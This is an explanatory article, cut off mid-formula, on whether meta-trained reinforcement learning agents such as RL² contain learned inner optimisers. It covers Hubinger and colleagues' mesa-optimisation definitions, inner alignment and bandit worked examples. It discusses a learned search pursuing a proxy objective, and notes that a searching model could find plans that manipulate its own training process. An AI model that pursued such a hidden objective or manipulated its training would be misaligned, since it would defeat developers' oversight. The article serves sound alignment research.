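# Do meta-trained agents contain learned inner optimisers? In-context exploration and the evidence for mesa-optimisation

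## How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In most current systems the agent is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights stop changing when training ends, but some agents can still learn after that.

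Researchers have trained networks with a memory on many related tasks, frozen the weights, and then given the networks new tasks. Some of these agents still improve over their first few attempts, often by trying out their options first and then keeping to the best one. Because their weights no longer change, the improvement has to come from what the networks do with their memory.

People who work on AI safety are interested in these agents because they worry that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one its designers intended. An agent that keeps improving after training ends looks like a good candidate, but whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on what produces the improvement, which in turn depends on how the agent was trained.

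### Policies, episodes and families of tasks

An agent picks its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting situation to an end point, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected return on one task.

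Reinforcement learning through weight updates is slow. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) noted that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed two hours. It attributed the gap largely to prior knowledge, which humans already have and the agent has to build from scratch.

Meta-training is meant to supply that knowledge by giving the agent many tasks instead of one. The training program draws them at random from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks together with their probabilities. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept, but a robot that has practised in many of them knows how kitchens generally work and only has to learn the particulars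 of a new one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of a racing driver on tracks of varying slipperiness. The basic driving skills are the same on every track, but the driver can only learn how slippery today's track is by driving on it.

Two processes of adaptation are now at work, one inside the other. The outer loop changes the weights, slowly, over many tasks. The inner loop is the change in behaviour within a single trial, a trial being a series of episodes on the same task through which the agent keeps its memory. (Usage varies: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, call this whole series an episode and use "trial" for one choice inside it.)

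Engineers can also write the inner process by hand, so that its workings are known. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the outer loop searches for starting weights from which a standard update rule reaches a good policy for a new task in one or a few steps. The agents discussed here have no hand-written rule for adapting. Their weights stay fixed during a trial, and any adaptation that occurs is a product of the outer loop's search.

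### The RL² set-up

A network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues trace this observation to work from 1990 onwards, and in particular to Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained a network on a series of related prediction tasks. At each step, they gave the network the correct answer to the previous step. After training, it could improve on a new task with no change to its weights. In 2016, Duan's group at Berkeley and OpenAI and Wang's group at DeepMind applied this method to reinforcement learning, where the agent is not given correct answers and sees only the rewards for its own actions.

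Both groups used recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes its inputs one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is its memory. The weights determine how each new input changes the hidden state and which action follows. In the version of Duan and colleagues, known as RL², training runs like this:

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution. It does not tell the agent which task it has drawn, and it sets the hidden state to a blank starting value.
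2. At every step the network receives the current state of the environment, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks whether the episode has just ended. From these and the old hidden state it computes a new hidden state and chooses the next action.
3. When an episode ends, the environment goes back to a starting situation. The task remains the same and the hidden state carries over.
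4. After a set number of episodes the trial is over. The program wipes the hidden state and draws a new task.
5. From the rewards of many such trials, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected return of the whole trial.

This procedure includes no instruction for the network to explore or to learn. The two papers used different off-the-shelf algorithms in the last step, so the adaptation has to come from how the procedure is set up.

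In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the rewards, and the network does not need them as input. A meta-trained agent does receive them as input, because the rewards within a trial are its evidence about which task it faces. Wang and colleagues tested this on bandits, tasks in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Without the reward input, their agents performed at chance.

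Learning across episodes depends on both the lasting memory and the trial-long return. In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, the agent gets two episodes in the same small maze and isn't told where the target is. It earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 with every step, so the best plan is to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the second. If the program wiped the memory between episodes, the agent would have to search again. If the outer loop scored each episode separately, training would not reward the agent for gathering information that is useful only in the next episode.

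Wiping the memory between trials ensures that anything the agent brings to a new trial is stored in its weights. The weights therefore come to hold what the tasks have in common, while the hidden state holds what is particular to the current task. Duan and colleagues argue that the agent must integrate everything it has seen and continually adapt its strategy, as long as different tasks call for different strategies. If one fixed policy did best in every maze, the outer loop could settle on that policy and the agent would have no need to adapt.

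Testing uses the same procedure without the fifth step, on newly drawn tasks. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) write the frozen agent as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t). This is the probability of action a_t at time t, given the current observation o_t and the context C_t, which is the usable record of the interaction so far. The weights θ stay fixed. Beck and colleagues point out that any policy that depends on the history could replace the recurrent network. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development from recurrent networks to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers can access a sequence of past steps directly instead of compressing it into one hidden state. Language-model agents can now practically adapt through either context or weight updates, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares what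 each contributes.

### Why the trained agent would explore

A two-armed bandit shows the effect of scoring the whole trial. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The other arm always gives 1 in half of all tasks and always gives 0 in the other half, and the agent doesn't know in advance which kind of task it faces. A trial consists of T pulls, and for simplicity later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

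An agent that never tests the unknown arm collects 0.6T. An agent that tests it first gets 0.5 on average from that pull, 0.1 less than from the safe arm, but the result shows which task it is in. Half of the time it then stays with an arm that yields 1, and half of the time it goes back to the safe arm at 0.6, so each later pull yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.8(T − 1).

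| Pulls in the trial (T) | Test first | Never test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 |

Testing the unknown arm lowers the return when the agent has only one pull, but raises it when there are two or more, because the agent can use what it learned in later pulls. The advantage over T pulls is 0.2T − 0.3. Each pull by which the agent delays the test reduces its return by 0.2, so it does best to test on the first pull. The agent doesn't need a preference for novelty to explore, because pulling the unknown arm first is part of the strategy with the highest return.

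Whether an agent should test the unknown arm depends on how long the trial lasts and how often that arm is good. In a trial of ten pulls, the test is worth making if the arm is good in more than about 13% of tasks; in a trial of two pulls, the threshold is about 43%. The outer loop samples tasks and favours weights that do better on average over the sample, without calculating these thresholds. If it succeeds completely, the result is a Bayes-optimal agent, which gets the highest expected return possible given the task distribution and what the agent has observed so far.

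The designers' choice of which rewards to count also matters. Beck and colleagues describe a variant of the objective in which the first episodes of a trial are unscored. With one unscored pull in the bandit, the test does not lower the score, so the agent should make it even if only a single scored pull follows (0.8 against 0.6). They note that an unscored period allows more risk-taking during exploration, which is harmless in a simulated bandit but could do harm in a real kitchen.

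Wang and colleagues built a task on the same principle with eleven arms. One arm gives a low reward but reveals which of the others gives the highest, and their trained agent pulls that arm first.

### Three questions to keep apart

The two-armed bandit also shows that a very simple mechanism may produce such behaviour. The best strategy is to pull the unknown arm, stay with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise go back to the safe one. A network could store this strategy as a fixed pair of reactions. It could also keep a running estimate of each arm's value, or calculate the expected total reward of several plans before each pull and follow the best. All three networks would make the same choices on this bandit, so those choices would not reveal which method a network uses.

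So we can ask three separate questions about a meta-trained agent: whether its behaviour improves within a trial, whether a learning or search algorithm produces the improvement, and, if so, what objective that algorithm optimises.

Improvement within a trial is the easiest to establish. To show it, researchers freeze the weights and plot reward against the number of pulls or episodes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context improvement. The usual explanation, which the survey presents as a hypothesis, is that the network's forward pass (the computation from input to action) carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm.

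A rival explanation is that the agent recognises tasks from training. Early agents of this type did well only on tasks similar to those in training, and Moeini and colleagues mention the possibility that the network identifies which training task the new one most resembles, then acts as if it were in that task. That would be enough for the safe-arm bandit, which has only two tasks to tell apart, but not for agents that cope with tasks unlike any they trained on. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses bandits in which the best arms at test time are the opposite of the best arms in training. Performance still rose as the context grew, which memorised training tasks cannot explain. The result leaves other explanations open, since a simple habit of repeating rewarded actions and dropping unrewarded ones would also find the reversed arms.

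Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from data to a policy. By that standard, any agent whose policy depends on its history contains one, including the network with two stored reactions. Duan and colleagues are then right almost by definition to describe the hidden state as the state of a "fast" learning algorithm. The narrower claim is that the network updates estimates, or compares candidate actions, in a way an observer could identify. Neither the training set-up nor a rising reward curve is enough to establish this, because the claim is about what happens inside the network.

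Even if the agent contains such an algorithm, the algorithm's objective is still unknown. Suppose a lamp lights up after each pull of the bandit, with a brightness proportional to the payout. A search that ranks the arms by expected payout and a search that ranks them by expected brightness make the same choices in every training trial. They earn the same return, so the outer loop does not favour either one. To find out which search the agent had learned, an experimenter would have to break the link between brightness and payout, for instance by dimming the lamp on the arm that pays more, and watch which arm the agent pulls.

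## What counts as an inner optimiser, and why the definitions disagree

Dimming the lamp would reveal what the agent's search is for, but only if the agent runs a search. Whether it does depends on what happens inside the network and on what counts as a search. Researchers define search differently, so their disagreement about meta-trained agents is partly about what the word means.

### The definition of 2019

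Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, along with the definition of an optimiser from which most of the discussion starts. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Planning programs meet this definition because they search through possible plans and pick one that does well, and training algorithms meet it because they search through possible weights.

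The definition concerns a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in the bottle, so an observer could describe it as maximising the amount of water that stays in, but the cap runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimising, by searching through possible objects for one that would hold the water. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers generally do not optimise anything themselves.

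A neural network can run an algorithm, and that algorithm might be a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the network, so that it predicts where different actions would lead before estimating their value. A network with enough capacity might learn something similar without anyone building it in. There would then be two optimisers: the training process, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimiser, and the trained network, which they call the mesa-optimiser. They use the second term for the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

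In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he and his co-authors had defined optimisers by their mechanism. The host, Daniel Filan, whose 2018 essay had supplied the bottle cap example, objected that it should be easier to predict that training will yield systems that behave as if they optimised something, because training selects mostly on behaviour and nobody can say very much about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed about how training works, but replied that a network that searches and a network with a collection of heuristics can produce the same results on every training task and then behave quite differently on a new one. Which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to favour some networks over others that score equally well. Estimating how likely training is to produce an optimiser therefore requires knowing what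 an optimiser looks like inside.

The drawback is that the definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and that with limited means of interpreting networks, it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. They were also unsure that search was the right property to pick. They were worried about systems that push steadily towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

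### Three objectives in one bandit

In the bandit with the lamp, the outer loop scores the agent on its total payout, which is the base objective. If the agent ranks the arms by how bright it expects the lamp to be, brightness is its mesa-objective, the criterion that its own search uses. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from the agent's choices. Hubinger and colleagues define it formally as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain the behaviour. Payout and brightness explain the choices in training equally well, so separating them requires a test such as dimming the lamp.

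Every system has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count. Even for a brick or a bottle cap, one can write down the objective "1 for doing what the system in fact does, 0 for anything else", which fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the system will do next. A system has a mesa-objective only if it performs a search. The bandit agent with two stored reactions therefore has no mesa-objective to compare with the payout. It can still do badly on a new task if its stored reactions don't suit that task.

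Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects the agent. This is easy to miss in meta-trained agents because they still receive rewards as input. If someone froze the weights and then changed the outer loop's scoring rule without changing the inputs, the agent would behave exactly as before. Its weights determine how it uses the reward signal, and they may or may not lead it to seek more reward.

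Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, which is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. A search for brightness lacks inner alignment. A search for payout has it, but the system still lacks outer alignment if the programmers attached the payouts to the wrong arms.

### Meta-optimisation, mesa-optimisation and RL²

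A meta-optimiser is a system whose task is to produce or improve an optimiser, such as a program that tunes another program's training algorithm. Lehman (2025), in a commentary on a reinforcement learning method by Oh and colleagues, describes the ultimate promise of meta-learning as automating the search for learning algorithms. In mesa-optimisation, by contrast, the task can be anything, and the trained model ends up optimising because that helps it do the task. "Meta" is Greek for above, and Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa" for below because the extra optimiser sits one level below the training process.

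RL² has features of both. Its designers wanted an agent that learns, and they chose the tasks and the memory for that purpose. But they wrote no inner learning algorithm, and the outer loop scored the agent only on its return. Hubinger and colleagues resolve this by treating such work as meta-learning that tries to use mesa-optimisation. They cite both 2016 papers and judge that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

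That wording is justifiably cautious. Hubinger and colleagues report the two groups' claims about their networks without endorsing them. As they summarise it, Wang and colleagues argue that the network must be running a learning procedure of its own because it can handle extremely varied environments without retraining. This infers a mechanism from behaviour, and the bottle cap example shows that such inferences can fail.

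Inner learning still counts under the 2019 definition if the designers wanted it, because the definition does not mention intentions. Intentions do matter for one of the two safety problems that Hubinger and colleagues describe, that a system may contain a powerful optimiser nobody intended. This problem hardly arises for an RL² agent that learns within a trial, since its designers hoped it would. The other problem, inner alignment, remains because even a mesa-optimiser that the designers wanted may optimise for something other than the reward. The designers of RL² wanted an agent that adapts, but they could specify what the adaptation was for only through the return.

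The designers' intentions also affect what we can infer from the result about other systems. Hubinger and colleagues expected that inducing mesa-optimisation in a system of that time would require an artificial set-up made for the purpose, and RL² comes close to being one. If its agents do contain optimisers, this shows that training can produce them when the tasks call for them, but leaves open how often they appear when the designers want something else.

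### What improvement with frozen weights proves

Wang and colleagues described their result as one reinforcement learning algorithm giving rise to a second, which runs in the network's activity while the weights stay fixed. In 2020 this description started a dispute among AI safety researchers. Some took it as a clear case of mesa-optimisation. They reasoned that if an inner optimiser needed only a memory, training by reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks to emerge, inner optimisers would be common and hard to avoid.

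The main reply was that the result follows from elementary theory. When an agent cannot see everything that matters about its situation, its best policy generally depends on what it has seen so far. In a bandit, that means exploring first, as the safe-arm example showed, so successful training will produce an agent whose performance improves while its weights are frozen. People call this a "learning algorithm" partly because bandits have long been used to test learning algorithms.

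Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a trained bandit agent searches internally. Suppose also that an agent would improve within the trial with probability 95% if it searches and 90% if it doesn't, since training rewards improvement in both cases. After they watch the agent improve, the probability of search rises to 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 21%, an increase of one percentage point. The same observation would change the mind of someone who doubted that training could find a policy with a useful memory much more, but that is a different question.

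The objection is only that we cannot tell from the reward curve whether describing the agent as running a second learning algorithm adds anything to describing it as conditioning its actions on its observations. Both descriptions can be true, so the objection doesn't show that the agent lacks a learning algorithm. Hubinger's own argument on AXRP supports the same conclusion: if behaviour in training cannot distinguish a search from a set of heuristics, then improvement within a trial is hardly evidence about which of them the network contains.

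In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues count machine learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through parameters. A network that has learned a learning algorithm would therefore seem to be a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no one would need to look for a planner inside it.

The phrase "learning algorithm" is the weak point because it covers very different things. Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate m of the average reward from an arm. After each reward r, it replaces m with m + α(r − m), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. If α is 1 for the first reward, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, m is simply the average of the rewards so far. But the derivative of ½(r − m)² with respect to m is −(r − m), so the same update is also a step of gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, on the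 squared prediction error. Someone can call the agent an optimiser on these grounds, and a critic can reply that the agent only performs a subtraction, without representing a squared error or comparing one value of m with another. Even if the update counts as optimisation, it optimises the accuracy of a prediction, which is very different from searching for plans to bring about an outcome.

### Why the agent cannot leave the learning to its weights

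The dispute also raised the question of why training would build a learning algorithm inside the network. The outer loop is already a sophisticated learning algorithm, and it could just find good values for the weights.

Speed is one answer. Suppose the outer loop adjusted the weights after every pull, and the weights held an estimate of the unknown arm's reward, starting at 0.7. If each update moved the estimate 1% of the way towards the latest reward, the agent would have to pull an arm that gives no reward 16 times before the estimate fell below the safe arm's 0.6, and a ten-pull trial would already be over. An agent that records the result in its memory can switch after one pull. Larger weight updates would help within the trial, but the weights also carry over to the next trial, where the unknown arm may be good. Memory works better because a single observation can change it completely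 and it is wiped when the trial ends.

Another answer is based on timing. The outer loop updates the network only after the agent has acted, so it cannot compute anything from the agent's current observations in time for the choice. If every efficient program that chooses well in some situation must perform a certain computation on what it observes there, then the network has to perform that computation.

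This argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. It applies to any policy, including one without a memory. It also doesn't explain why the agent needs a memory, because an outer loop that updated after every step could in principle store the same information in the weights. That leaves only the computation within a single forward pass, which many people would hesitate to call learning because it changes nothing lasting. Language models are the best counterexample. To continue a text well, a model has to work out what the writer is doing, and it may have to do so within one pass. For recurrent bandit agents, though, the argument from speed is the better explanation.

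We cannot tell from either argument what kind of computation the network has to perform. In the safe-arm bandit, it might only have to check whether the last pull gave a reward.

### How ordinary the conditions are

Training can produce an agent that adapts within a trial when its observations carry information about reward and its own past actions, it has persistent memory, and it trains on a distribution of tasks. Wang's and Duan's groups arranged all four conditions deliberately, but most reinforcement learning meets them anyway. In most games, the screen shows what the player has just done and whether things are going well. Agents for complicated environments usually have some form of memory, and an agent without one can sometimes leave traces in its surroundings and read them later.

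The last condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. A single maze is a small task distribution if the agent starts from a random position. Even with a fixed start, an agent that picks its actions partly at random will reach the same junction by different routes, and has to handle all of them.

If this is right, there is no sharp boundary between meta-trained agents and ordinary agents with a memory. Nearly every capable agent then "contains an inner reinforcement learning algorithm" in the weak sense, so the phrase no longer singles out a danger. People who make this argument usually add that they fear learned planning rather than adaptation, and that they regard widespread inner adaptation as a weak sign that learned planning will follow as agents grow.

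Others doubt that it matters even then. They think an agent whose source code makes no provision for planning will never plan well enough to be dangerous, and that the advanced systems worth worrying about will have a planner that humans wrote. They accept only the narrower warning that developers should not conclude a system cannot plan just because nobody programmed it to. Defenders of the concern answer that learned methods have often overtaken hand-written ones, and that the same may happen with planning. They also point to an intermediate case in which designers choose a network architecture that encourages planning without forcing it. The two sides make different predictions about future systems, and experiments on bandits cannot show which is right.

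The word "learner" is blurred in the same way, as a series of bandits with ever wider task distributions shows. In the first, the unknown arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1. In the next, the reward can be any amount between them, then it becomes random, and finally the odds drift during the trial. The ideal agent in the first bandit only has to recognise which of two familiar tasks it faces. In the last it has to estimate, revise and forget, and most people would call it a learner. Yet at every stage it predicts rewards from the history using a good model of the task distribution, and a separate learning algorithm does not clearly appear at any of them.

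### Search and control

The dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish search from control, two ways of reaching a goal. A system that searches compares several candidate actions or plans before acting, while a controller responds to feedback without comparing candidates. A thermostat is a controller because it switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without predicting the effects of alternatives. A route planner searches because it generates several routes and scores them before the drive begins.

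A thermostat and a system that searches can both steer the world reliably towards an outcome, but the 2019 definition covers only the system that searches. One argument for keeping the definition that narrow is that a system that searches with a model of the world can find plans that nobody has tried, which a thermostat can't do. If the model also covers the training process, some of those plans may involve manipulating that process.

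The counterargument is that a controller can be more complex than a thermostat. An inner process that revises value estimates from reward can adapt to situations absent from training and produce behaviour that its designers did not foresee, without comparing plans. If the concern is capable systems with the wrong aim, a definition that excludes such a process may leave out part of the problem. Someone might even find a way to prevent learned search, and learned controllers might then cause the trouble instead. Hubinger and colleagues raised this doubt in their footnote.

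Control can be a good substitute for search. Engineers search when they cannot work out the answer directly. Once they have solved the equations, a controller can apply the solution at every moment without comparing options, just as a formula for an integral avoids adding up thousands of thin strips. A network that chooses perfectly might therefore have learned either to search or to apply a solution. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a mesa-optimiser.

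### Four programs that play the same bandit

The safe-arm bandit is small enough to write the alternatives out in full. Suppose that before each trial the agent reads the safe arm's payoff, s, and the number of pulls, T, from a display. In training, s is always 0.6 and T is always at least 2. As before, the unknown arm always pays 1 in half of the tasks and always pays 0 in the other half.

The first program is a fixed rule. It ignores the display, tests the unknown arm once, keeps choosing it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to the safe arm.

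Before the first pull, the second program calculates the expected returns of two plans and adopts the plan with the higher figure. If it never tests, it gets sT. If it tests first and then follows the result, it gets 0.5 + (T − 1)(0.5 + 0.5s) on average. It can ignore plans that test later, because delay only shortens the time in which the result is useful. This program is an optimiser by the 2019 definition because it has a space of plans, even if only two, and scores them with an explicit formula for the return.

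These two programs behave identically in training. With s at 0.6, testing is the better plan whenever T is 2 or more, so both always test. If the display instead shows a safe payoff of 0.9 and two pulls, testing yields 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 on average, and staying with the safe arm yields 1.8. The calculator stays with the safe arm, but the fixed rule still tests and earns 0.35 less on average.

An experimenter who sees an agent stay with the safe arm here can rule out the fixed rule, but can't conclude that the agent calculates, because a larger set of rules would produce the same choice. If s runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and T from 1 to 10, there are 90 possible displays, and a table with 90 entries can match the calculator on every one of them. Hubinger and colleagues state explicitly that a model of this type, which learns the right output for each input separately, is never a mesa-optimiser.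 The experimenter can tell the table from the calculator only when the display shows something the table has no entry for, such as eleven pulls.

The third program does not even have that weakness. Algebra on the two plans shows that testing is better exactly when s is less than T/(T + 1). With two pulls the threshold is 0.67, so the agent should test when s is 0.6 but not when it is 0.9. With twenty pulls the threshold is 0.95, so the agent should test at both values. The third program computes this fraction and compares it with s, so it makes the same choice as the calculator on every display, however large T becomes. It does this without considering any plans or estimating any returns. As with the bottle cap, the optimising happened beforehand, whether a person derived the threshold or an outer loop found it.

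To separate the threshold from a calculation, the experimenter would have to vary something the threshold takes for granted, most obviously the share of tasks in which the unknown arm is good. Suppose the display also shows this share, p, and the calculator uses it. The old threshold now fails, but a new one exists, which is testing when s is less than pT/(1 + p(T − 1)). In a problem this simple, one can always find another shortcut. For chess or an unfamiliar maze, no one knows a short formula, and a table would be far too big for any network. Correct choices across many new situations are therefore better evidence of search in these larger problems than in a two-armed bandit, although the evidence is still indirect.

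The fourth program keeps a running estimate of each arm's value. It reads the safe arm's value from the display and starts its estimate for the unknown arm at 0.7. Once it has pulled the unknown arm, it uses the average of the rewards received there. At each pull it picks the arm with the higher estimate. In training it behaves like the other three. With a safe payoff of 0.9 and two pulls, it stays with the safe arm and so passes the test that ruled out the fixed rule, but only because 0.7 is less than 0.9, regardless of how many pulls there are. With twenty pulls it still doesn't try the unknown arm, although doing so would raise the average total reward from 18 to 18.55. Ruling out this program therefore takes a second display.

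The program with running estimates is also the hardest to classify. It scores two options and takes the one with the higher score. Read literally, the 2019 definition counts this as search, because it sets no minimum number of options. But if comparing two scores is enough, a great many networks are mesa-optimisers, and the term loses its connection with the planning systems that prompted it. A stricter definition would have to specify how many options a system must compare, or how far ahead it must look, and neither the 2019 definition nor the later dispute settled that.

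The table classes the four programs by the definitions in use. All four earn the same return in training.

| Definition | Fixed rule | Running estimates | Threshold formula | Calculator of expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm in the broad sense of Beck and colleagues (any function from data to a policy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues (internal search with a represented objective) | No | Only if comparing two estimates counts as search | No | Yes |
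| Search or control | Control | Control, or a very small search | Control | Search |
| Learner in the narrow sense (revises estimates as rewards come in) | No | Yes | No, it only tells two known tasks apart | No, it only tells two known tasks apart |
| Maximiser of return, judged by behaviour on new values of s and T | On some displays | On some displays | Yes | Yes |

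## Theory: what the training objective demands of the agent

The training objective does not distinguish between the four bandit programs, but it still tightly constrains the agent's behaviour. For any task distribution, theory specifies which choices bring the highest expected return after each possible history, and a perfectly trained agent has to make those choices. The theory is much less decisive about whether the agent has to search to make them.

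### An unknown task as a partly observed world

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities, so the best policy needs no memory.

The best action for a meta-trained agent can depend on what it has already seen as well as on where it is. In one of Duan and colleagues' mazes, an agent at a junction should turn left if it has already searched the right-hand branch, and right if it has already searched the left-hand one. Theorists deal with this by treating the identity of the task as a part of the world's state that the agent cannot see and that stays the same throughout the trial. The agent then faces one partly observed world instead of many different tasks.

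The agent cannot base its actions on the hidden part, but it can base them on its belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each possibility. After each observation, an ideal agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each task by the probability that this task would have produced the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the safe-arm bandit, the belief state is a single number, the probability that the unknown arm is good. It starts at 0.5 and becomes 1 or 0 after one pull of that arm.

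Combining the visible state s with the belief b gives a new decision process in which nothing relevant is hidden. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) points out that this is the standard treatment of partly observed worlds, applied to a task whose rules are unknown. Theorists call this process a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and Hoppmann and Scholz call the pair (s, b) a hyperstate. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019), the best policy for the new process is the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown task, and it depends on the past only through the hyperstate. So an agent that seems to change its policy as it learns may only be updating its belief while following a single fixed policy that maps states and beliefs to actions.

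A belief state can also be much smaller than the history it summarises. After ten pulls of an arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0, there are 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible numbers of successes. If the arm's odds stay the same throughout the trial, the agent needs to remember only the number of successes and the number of pulls.

In this process, exploring is an action like any other, and the agent can weigh what it would gain and lose by it. A Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only as far as this raises its expected return within the trial, as *VariBAD* (2019) emphasises. It would not take a detour to learn the colour of the walls if the colour had no bearing on the reward. It also cannot match an agent that knows the task from the start. Hoppmann and Scholz's racing driver loses time in the first race by testing the brakes. In the safe-arm bandit, an agent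 that knew which task it faced would get 0.8T on average over T pulls, while the Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.8T − 0.3. Training cannot remove the difference of 0.3, because it comes from not knowing the task at the start.

In most tasks, nobody can compute the belief exactly, let alone plan with it. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents meta-training as a way to learn an approximation. A recurrent agent such as RL² represents the belief implicitly in its hidden state, while other methods train part of the network to represent it explicitly.

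### What an uncertain arm is worth

In the safe-arm bandit, one pull is enough to learn what the unknown arm pays. Most real uncertainty takes longer to resolve. Suppose that an arm pays 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, and that x stays the same throughout a trial. At the start, x has a uniform prior, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

The chance of a success on the first pull is the average of x, which is 1/2. The chance of two successes in a row is the average of x², which is 1/3. Given a success on the first pull, the chance of another is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. By symmetry, the chance of a success after a failure is 1/3.

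Now give the agent two pulls and a second arm that always pays s, where s lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it gets 1/2 on average from that pull. Half of the time it succeeds, stays with the arm and expects another 2/3. Otherwise it switches and gets s. The total is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s = 5/6 + s/2.

An agent that pulls only the known arm earns an average of 2s over two pulls. Trying the unknown arm first is better when s is below 5/9 (about 0.556). At s = 0.55, trying it first yields an average of 1.108, compared with 1.1 from the known arm alone, even though the unknown arm's mean is only 0.5. With one pull left and the same s, the agent should take the known arm.

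The unknown arm is worth more than its mean because the agent can keep it if the result is good and drop it if the result is bad. We can express this worth as a price. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) describes a game in which a player pays a fixed price for every pull of an arm, keeps the reward and may stop at any time. The critical price, above which the player should not even start, is the arm's Gittins index for the remaining number of pulls. With two pulls and a uniform prior, it comes to 5/9. The same calculation for other numbers of pulls gives:

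| Pulls left | Mean reward of the unknown arm | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.616 |

The index also depends on how quickly pulls reveal the arm's quality. The unknown arm in the safe-arm bandit also has a mean of 0.5, but its index with two pulls left is 0.667, because a single pull fully reveals its quality. An agent that remembered only each arm's mean could not get both cases right.

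Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. With two arms of the kind just described, an agent that has made 70 pulls could have seen 62,196 different combinations of successes and failures. With ten arms the number is about 10¹⁹, far too many for a planner to consider one by one. The index theorem makes this unnecessary if the arms are independent, the trial never ends and rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. Under those conditions, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal, and each arm's index can be calculated without considering the other arms.

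Most experiments with meta-trained agents use trials of a fixed length, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample in which the index strategy chooses the wrong arm when the number of pulls is finite and all rewards count equally. However, the strategy came very close to the optimum in the simulations of *On Bayesian index policies*, which covered two arms and up to 70 pulls. The index strategy is therefore a good benchmark for a trained agent, although it is not always optimal.

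### How training approaches the optimum

The outer loop contains no step that computes a belief or an index. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a technical report from DeepMind, explain why a trained agent should nevertheless behave as if it had computed them. Let P(θ) be the probability of task θ in the task distribution. A policy π then has the expected return

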